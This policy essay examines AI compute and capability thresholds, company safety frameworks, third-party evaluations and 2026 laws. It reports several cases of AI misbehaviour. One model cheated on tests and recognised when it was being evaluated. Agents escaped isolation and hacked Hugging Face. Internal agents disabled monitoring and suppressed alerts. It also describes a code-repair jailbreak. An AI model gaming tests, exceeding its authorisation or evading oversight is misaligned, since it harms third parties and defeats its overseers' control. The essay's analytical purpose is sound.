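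Dean and Larsen say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure, though this figure does not come from a trial. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be spending 26%. Auditors could then confirm a fall from 66%, but not whether a company had slightly exceeded a 20% limit.

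The definition of capabilities research is another weakness. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't draw a clear boundary around it, and they worry particularly about misclassified work and about compute outside the company's own records. Both can distort the figures without anyone lying. The number 20% is precise, but what it measures is partly a matter of judgement, as it is with many capability thresholds.

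A limit on the share of compute used for research also loosens as a company's total compute grows. Once the total has risen 3.3-fold, 20% of it equals 66% of the original total. That would take about ten months if the company's compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assumed for the whole field. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research, which would not loosen with growth, although better algorithms would still let researchers do more under it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a simpler option for a temporary pause, in which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference. Auditors could check this more easily because they would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

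Companies have little reason to accept such limits alone, and a government might fear helping a foreign rival. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, proposes encouraging companies to move resources away from risky automated research only after that research passes a set threshold.

ChinaTalk argues that restricting American companies' compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability requires several times as much compute as the last. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, cutting training compute 3.3-fold lowers a model's score by about 0.2 points, equivalent to four to five months of progress at the frontier. The full setback would be larger, since the same cut would also slow the search for better algorithms.

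## Tests of models: can a capability threshold be measured and enforced?

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Testing a model for the dangerous ability itself avoids this problem, because a good test would find the ability however the developer produced it.

Most capability thresholds come from safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies describe the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take once a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but companies still largely choose their own thresholds.

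### How a developer sets a threshold

To set a capability threshold, a developer first defines the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred.

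Both definitions depend on a comparison. For CB-2, Anthropic compares the model's help with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic used the previous year's models instead, each new model might seem to add little even as the total help grew large. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also advise developers to choose a suitable baseline before deciding whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial".

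The developer then needs tests that approximate the harm without causing it. Written questions are cheap to run but measure only knowledge. Experts can also spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model, or researchers can give people laboratory work and see whether those with access to the model do better than those without it.

It also has to decide what result would count as crossing the threshold. A score fixed in advance is hard to dispute afterwards, but it may turn out to measure the wrong thing. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new approach made the policy more flexible, but made it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic had crossed its own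 threshold.

Finally, the developer attaches safeguards to the threshold. For CB-1, Anthropic uses protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), rewards for people who find ways past them, and security against theft of the model.

### Measurement near the line

In June 2026 METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

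GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
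| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, the simple formula for training compute came within about 6% of the detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. If a regulator had set a threshold at 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. A rough measurement is good enough when a model is well below a threshold, but much less useful when it is close to one and a regulator most needs an answer.

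Experiments with people measure the feared harm more directly, but their results can be imprecise. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those helped by mid-2025 AI models completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those without AI help. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. With so few successes, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 7.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to 12%.

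The trial is therefore modestly reassuring about the models it tested. It also suggests that a model with extensive knowledge of biology is not necessarily useful to a novice in a laboratory. But the trial is out of date, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for 2026 models. Recruiting volunteers and running the experiments take months, while developers release new models every few weeks.

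Faster tests become uninformative once models score close to the maximum, because a perfect score doesn't show how far beyond the test a model's ability extends. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on that report, notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability. A low score on a hard test is still good evidence that a model lacks an ability.

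Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report raises this problem, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

Because tests near a threshold are uncertain, developers often have to act before they know whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI did this repeatedly in 2026 with its two upper levels for cyberattack ability. OpenAI defines a model as "High" if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to the software's maker, or can meaningfully help with a complex, stealthy intrusion. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

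In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

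OpenAI had further evidence by 1 September, when it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

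These results are impressive, but they do not by themselves settle whether the model met OpenAI's definition, which requires attacks on "many" critical systems. The expert assessments OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough, and it decided that it was, against its commercial interest in a quick release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to extend access to people who defend computer systems. The Critical threshold thus triggered restrictions but did not prevent the release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, are supposed to catch the remaining requests, about one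 in twelve.

Against someone who wants to misuse Astra, these safeguards are deterrence by denial, and they work even if the attacker has never heard of OpenAI's levels.

Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out makes sense if missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Legitimate users bear some of the harm from false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

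### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 depended heavily on how it had worded the threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but found that it had not reached CB-2. These findings are compatible because a model can greatly help a weapons team without replacing a leading specialist. But a reader worried about well-funded terrorists might care more about the first finding.

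On 26 May, two weeks before it published this finding, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold to match the threat more closely. There is no evidence that the old wording would have produced a different result. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a convenient change when the same company sets the threshold and runs the tests.

Anthropic already maintains the protections that CB-1 requires, so at that threshold the quality of the safeguards matters more than measuring the model's capabilities. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a gap in one of the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A developer can therefore classify a model correctly and still fail to block misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company has since tried to improve its checks, completing an automated system in October 2026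 for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The system is intended to match or beat all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme.

### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the clearest case of a company approaching its own limit. Anthropic wanted the threshold to give early warning of recursive self-improvement, the process behind MAIM's main red line. Under its policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

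Doubling the speed means making two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give

3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

Two years of ninefold increases make an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the threshold requires an 81-fold increase in a single year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might produce much less.

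In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

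METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. It found that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate may or may not have doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

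Experts who saw or read this evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading the later investigation, thought it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Altman identified the same imprecision in military red lines, and here it persisted even though the testers had unusually good access.

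On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones had done. Zinner points out that a warning based on benchmark results could come too late, because the research behind those results has already happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can a test result, and Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its decision.

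Anthropic had also rewritten this threshold twice since February, in April and July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company says the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold that changes as a model approaches it gives little reassurance to anyone relying on it, though some revision is inevitable when nobody has used the threshold before.

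### Do companies obey their own thresholds?

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, came close to a cap. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

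Anthropic's policy argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This is the race described earlier, in which a state that doubts its rival's restraint has reason to keep going. The argument may be correct, but it means the original pledge was weakest when keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice.

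The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that has crossed the research threshold. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, but Anthropic's own are worse. Anthropic has not committed to stop if several companies have comparable models and a competitor lacks strong safeguards, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

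Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic can alter the policy at any time, so the whole arrangement depends on trust.

The companies were more restrained in late 2026 than this criticism implies. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is strong evidence that internal testing can affect a company's decisions.

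The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence for capability thresholds, because the tests had found a problem with how the model behaved, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. The two are connected, since OpenAI requires Critical models to have safeguards against unauthorised actions as well as misuse. But OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both Astra's possible Critical status and the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face as reasons for stronger precautions. Nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the threshold made on its own.

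On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, and a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for this wait. Acting alone, Anthropic therefore adopted about a sixth to a quarter of the delay he recommended. That is real restraint, and it gives a rough idea of how far one company will go without its competitors.

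### Deterrence or self-restraint

Deterrence requires an actor to expect a penalty from someone else. A company that writes a threshold, tests its own models and decides what to do about the results is mostly restraining itself. It controls both the chance of detection and the chance of a response, and it can revise the threshold before a model crosses it.

Self-restraint can work if the people in charge care about the danger, but they have less incentive to prevent it than the public does. Suppose a delay would cost a company $500 million, and releasing a model now has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, ten times the cost of waiting. If the company expects to bear only 5% of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $250 million. Releasing the model is then more profitable than waiting, even if everyone agrees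 on the size of the risk.

Publishing a framework adds some outside pressure. Employees can object if managers ignore it, customers can leave and journalists can compare the company's promises with its actions. Investors matter too, since a company can face legal liability for misleading readers of a stock-market filing. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's November decision in its newsroom or on its policy page. All these pressures depend on outsiders finding out what the company knows.

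### Recommendations and outside testers

Raman and colleagues want thresholds to depend less on developers' judgement, with governments, researchers and the public helping to set them. They recommend a margin of safety so that developers act before a model becomes dangerous. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce.

A safety margin makes sense when measurements are as uncertain as METR's, but its size is hard to choose. Anthropic's early policy aimed for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing could not yet support a precise number. A wide margin would also have covered many harmless models and given their developers good reason to argue for an exception.

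Another proposal, by Leonie Koessler and colleagues, is to define thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm instead of by capability. Such a threshold would account for safeguards and for how many people might want to misuse a model. Raman and colleagues reply that estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain that they may give a very wide range instead of a clear cutoff. Capability is easier to measure, but it is only a proxy for risk.

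Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its own promises. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, along with limits on the speed of self-improvement. A law would address the problem of competitors who refuse to slow down, at least within one country.

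Outside testers have already improved companies' claims. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, and METR expected the company to revise the report in response. METR's November review of the August report drew on the private version and showed that "less than two" poorly described an estimate so close to two.

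The terms of access have often limited what testers could tell the public. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information, though METR says it did not change its conclusions during OpenAI's review. Anthropic could have vetoed an October review of a different part of its August report but removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, however, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

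Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help competitors go faster. That worry is reasonable, but a government inspector bound to secrecy could see the same evidence without publishing it, and could also have the power to act on it.

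Anthropic has since loosened its terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, which makes it harder for the company to hide that a model has crossed a threshold or to mislead people about it. METR still cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model, and it has this access because Anthropic agreed to it.

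## The record of AI laws that use thresholds

Governments, unlike METR, can compel companies to report and fine them for refusing. The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The United States had a national rule of this kind from October 2023 until January 2025. None of these rules caps the amount of compute a developer may use.

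| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Second criterion | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can designate other models | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission |
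| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | The legislature, after a yearly state review |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | The legislature |
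| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Advanced technology and a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights | Assess and reduce risks, report the results to the government | 30 million won (about $20,000) | The government, by decree |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training runs, security measures and red-teaming results | None in the order itself | The Commerce Department |

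Illinois's SB 315 also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's.

### California's two tests

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It calls anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving work to those later stages.

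California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

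The $1 million penalty also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and hid an incident would break the law but not face this fine. Such a company could easily exist, because at the prices given earlier, the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $35 million in 2026, which a start-up with rich investors could afford before selling anything.

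Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports critics' concern about a "regulatory cliff", where a small increase in a company's size brings a sudden increase in duties. The bank studies suggest that a few companies just above a threshold might shrink to avoid even modest duties. But keeping revenue below $500 million would be expensive, so companies would be more likely to use less compute in a training run.

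Legislators have also considered thresholds based on cost. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version of New York's bill that added training-cost criteria of about $100 million and $5 million. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. This resource threshold would cover an efficient developer even if all its training runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

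### Covering a model below the line

The EU's AI Act has the broadest provision for efficient models, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, abilities, degree of autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

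The Commission could use this power to designate a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but designation takes more work than counting operations. The Commission has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider might also release the model for download before the process finishes.

Changing the threshold is easier in Europe than in California. The Commission can adopt a new figure, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, according to Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. The legislature then has to pass a new law to change the threshold.

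Suppose a new threshold takes effect a year after the department recommends it. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the time of the recommendation would take about 3.3 × 10^25 by then. To recommend a threshold that would be right on the day it took effect, the department would have to predict that fall, using estimates of progress that researchers dispute.

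### Penalties compared with revenue

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns about $38,000 a minute. The maximum penalties look like this beside that figure:

| Law | Maximum for one violation | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About $20,000 | About half a minute |
| California | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| EU | $600 million | 11 days |

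California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly (2025). Even $10 million would have been less than four and a half hours of revenue for this company.

Under Becker's condition, a penalty deters a violation only if its size times the chance of paying it exceeds the gain, so these American fines can do little alone. If a company expects regulators to catch half of all violations, a $1 million California fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000. At the same odds, the EU's maximum fine would deter violations worth up to $300 million. That would be enough to deter the firm in the earlier example, which gains $200 million by skipping safety tests. Under California's law, the firm would have to risk more than 400 separate fines before the expected cost exceeded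 its gain.

California's duties are easy to meet, though, and a company would gain much less than $200 million by breaking them. Publishing a framework and reporting an incident take staff time and may embarrass the company. If a company already writes safety reports, a small fine and the bad publicity of a lawsuit may be enough to make it comply. Whistleblower protection also raises the chance of detection, because employees usually know about an incident long before the state does.

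SB 53 also makes a large developer liable for failing to follow its own published framework. This gives legal force to the capability thresholds that companies write for themselves, but it gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to pause training at a precise point risks a penalty if it carries on, which it could avoid by promising only to "consider" pausing.

Besides fining a provider, the Commission can require it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. If our $20 billion company made a quarter of its revenue in the EU from one model, losing that market for 44 days would cost as much as the maximum fine. Withdrawal could also be a more credible threat than a large fine, because the company would lose revenue immediately, while it was still arguing its case.

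No fine under any of these compute-based rules appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), California's emergency office is due to publish its first annual summary of reported incidents, anonymized and aggregated, in 2027. Until then, the public can't easily tell how often companies have used the reporting system.

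### An attack the law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing site described earlier. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to California's attorney general, the attack lasted more than two days and hundreds of agents coordinated their actions.

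An AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked another company, but California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack was close to what the law's supporters had in mind.

That threshold is based on harm, not compute. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Even an extremely alarming break-in at a software company could fall far short of both standards.

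One category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack apparently did not meet that standard either. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI later disclosed a problem that sounds closer to meeting it, in which agents used inside the company disabled monitoring and suppressed its alerts.

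Legislators had deliberately narrowed SB 53. According to the California Assembly's official analysis, the changes included limiting some categories of incident to those that actually caused harm. The analysis called the final approach "very light-touch". Opponents still thought the law went too far. In 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported a complaint from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the law made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. Less than a year later, one of those risks had materialised, but it did not cause the kind of harm that would have required a report.

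OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so it met the revenue criterion. Whether its experimental models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP is not public, so the case reveals little about the compute threshold. It does show that a developer the law was meant to cover can still have no duty to report a serious failure, because of a second threshold later in the statute.

### Repairing the law, and going around it

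In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including broader incident reporting that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later the state produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report written with advice from four outside experts.

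The recommendations listed in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and those CalMatters describes would all leave the 10^26 figure unchanged. They mainly address the incidents the law missed and the state's lack of power to intervene. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones. The state would license independent auditors and might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors currently feel "soft pressure" to keep AI companies happy so the companies will keep working with them.

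The recommendations could still make the compute threshold less important. The governor's office proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says they would apply to major developers of advanced models. If the standards covered all AI companies, training compute would no longer determine who had to meet them, but if they covered only major developers, legislators would again have to define "major developer".

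Two of the proposals go beyond triggers. The first would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they used to automate AI development, information that Dean and Larsen's method for limiting research compute also requires. The cap would have the same problem of deciding which work counts.

The other would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. According to UA.News, the order would take effect at once, the developer could challenge it in court, and the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. This would be deterrence by denial, and it wouldn't depend on how much compute the model had used. A shutdown would come too late for any model whose parameters had already left the company.

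None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about how safely it worked. Both are general legal claims that apply regardless of how much compute a company used to train its model. Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, which companies also may not build or test without proper safeguards if they could hurt people, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

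The investigation that led to the suit gave the state information it might not have received under SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. He also accuses it of obstructing the investigation and of answering subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. OpenAI says that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

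The financial risk could be much larger than SB 53's fines. In 2019, three companies paid $305 million to settle an earlier California nuisance case over lead paint. California wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state considers risky, pay damages and change how it works. Under Becker's condition, giving up profits would not deter a company that expected to escape penalties half the time, so damages and court orders would have to provide the remaining deterrence.

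General liability covers harms that legislators failed to foresee, but it usually applies only after the harm is done, and a company can't know in advance exactly what a court will consider reasonable. With a threshold, a developer can know before training begins that it has duties. The two work better together because reports filed under a threshold can later help a court decide whether a company ignored a danger it knew about.

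### 10^25 or 10^26?

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, those models fell below the compute threshold for "frontier models" in California's SB 53, and the law did not require Anthropic to publish reports on them. Anthropic could still have duties as a frontier developer if it had trained or begun training at least one model above the threshold.

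McCandlish's claim remains unverified. Checking it would require training records for each model, including the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The claim is plausible because GPT-5 was already an example of a leading developer improving a model while using less compute. It fits less well with forecasts that dozens of models would exceed 10^26 by about the end of 2026, although other developers may account for most of those.

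Anthropic proposes a national threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would match the EU's figure. A company that sells in Europe would therefore already have to calculate whether its models exceed it. The rules would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden only its rivals. But the same rule can still hurt a smaller rival more, because a large company spreads the cost over more revenue.

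David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and favour rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure. EconoTimes summarises his remarks and gives no calculation or list of models to support the 10^27 figure.

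Sacks has a good point about a compute threshold used alone, because many modest companies could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. However, Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If it defined them as SB 53 does, a company with $50 million in revenue could train a model at 10^25 FLOP without taking on the large developers' duties. The proposal's burden on small companies therefore depends more on the definition of "large" than on the compute figure.

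McCandlish's claim and Sacks's figure can both be true. A few of the largest models may use 10^27 FLOP while most commercially important ones use less than a tenth of that. In that case, a threshold close to the largest runs would miss most of the models people use. But if nearly all dangerous models need 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 would mostly create paperwork. Publishing compute totals for existing models would help show how many models each threshold would cover, but testing would still be needed to find out which ones are dangerous.

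### Leaving the decision to officials

The federal government took a different approach in a 2026 executive order, which sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, determine which models it covers. An official with access to classified information can base those decisions on what a model does, however little compute its developer used, and can revise them without waiting for new legislation. Developers also can't avoid coverage just by using slightly less compute in a training run.

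The drawback is that a developer may not know where the limit is until it has crossed it. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily shut down its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The administration's reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to it. In *AI #173*, the commentator thezvi writes that officials phoned Amodei and complained that he had not taken the problem seriously enough when he explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model.

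According to thezvi, the supposed jailbreak was a request for Fable to fix some code. The model would find and repair security flaws, and a user could then use the repair to identify the flaw and exploit it. Fable refused direct requests to attack a server. Two models already on sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same flaws. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, but thezvi thought this was impossible without also removing the model's ability to write secure code.

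This is one critic's account, and officials may have had reasons they did not publish. Still, the episode shows that an official can threaten a company with a much larger loss than a typical fine. If the two models had brought in half of a company's $20 billion in annual revenue, losing them for seven days would have cost it about $190 million, or 190 times California's maximum penalty for a violation.

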